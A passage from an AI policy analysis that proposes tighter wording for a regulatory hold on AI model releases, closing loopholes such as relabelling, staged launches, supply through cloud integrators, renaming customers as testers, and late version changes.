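Relabelling defeats the name trigger. A developer can keep the old name for a much stronger model, or put a strong model in a cheaper line. The trigger should therefore depend on the reasons for clearance:

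> A changed or new model needs clearance unless the reasons for an earlier clearance still apply to it, whatever the developer calls it.

A developer can also split one release into many small ones. An update can arrive in steps too small to need a review, and a launch can start with a few chosen customers and then widen. OpenAI staged GPT-6 Astra's launch in this way, and Meta offered Muse Wonder to developers first and planned to add it to its Muse assistant later. Both companies had ordinary reasons for staging a launch, but the narrow clause would give others an incentive to keep each stage just short of "public". The middle clause has the opposite weakness, because once reviewers clear the first stage, nothing stops the developer from widening it. Two sentences would cover both kinds of splitting:

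> The reviewing body must compare each update with the last version it fully reviewed. A clearance covers only the kinds of user and access it names.

Moving the launch to an integrator works because all three clauses bind only the developer. Fable 5.2 was available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic, and Google Cloud offers both a version that Anthropic manages and one that Google manages. A developer could leave the launch to a cloud company and argue that it had not made the model available itself. The clause should bind anyone who controls the supply:

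> A person supplies a model if that person can stop it from answering a user, even if the user deals with someone else. An integrator commits no offence unless it knew, or ought to have known, that the model was on hold.

Calling customers testers would turn the middle clause's exemption into a general preview. A tighter definition would make Stripe's early use of Fable 5 count as supply:

> A tester is a person who has access to the model only to evaluate it, may not use its output for any other purpose, and reports the findings to the reviewing body.

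A developer that sells one model under two names can submit the safer version and supply the other. The same wording should apply to Fable and Mythos and to any later pair:

> A hold on a model covers every product that uses the same weights. A clearance covers only the safeguards that it describes.

The version that reviewers test may also differ from the one that customers get. GPT-6.2 changed shortly before its launch, and OpenAI believes that some early reviewers missed the improvements, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*. OpenAI presented the late changes as improvements, but a late change could just as easily add a fault. The clearance should therefore identify exactly what the reviewers examined:

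> A clearance applies only to the version whose identifier it states, apart from urgent repairs that add no new abilities.

Under this last sentence, a developer that keeps improving a model until the day before launch would have to either release the cleared version or wait longer to release the improved one. Quick tests on the final version could shorten that wait to a few days.

Better wording can't do much to hold back GLM-5.2, because the middle clause already forbids Z.ai to publish the weights and the company could ignore it. The table's "held on paper" would then mean that a British cloud company waits for clearance while anyone with a fast connection and enough computers downloads the model and runs it immediately.
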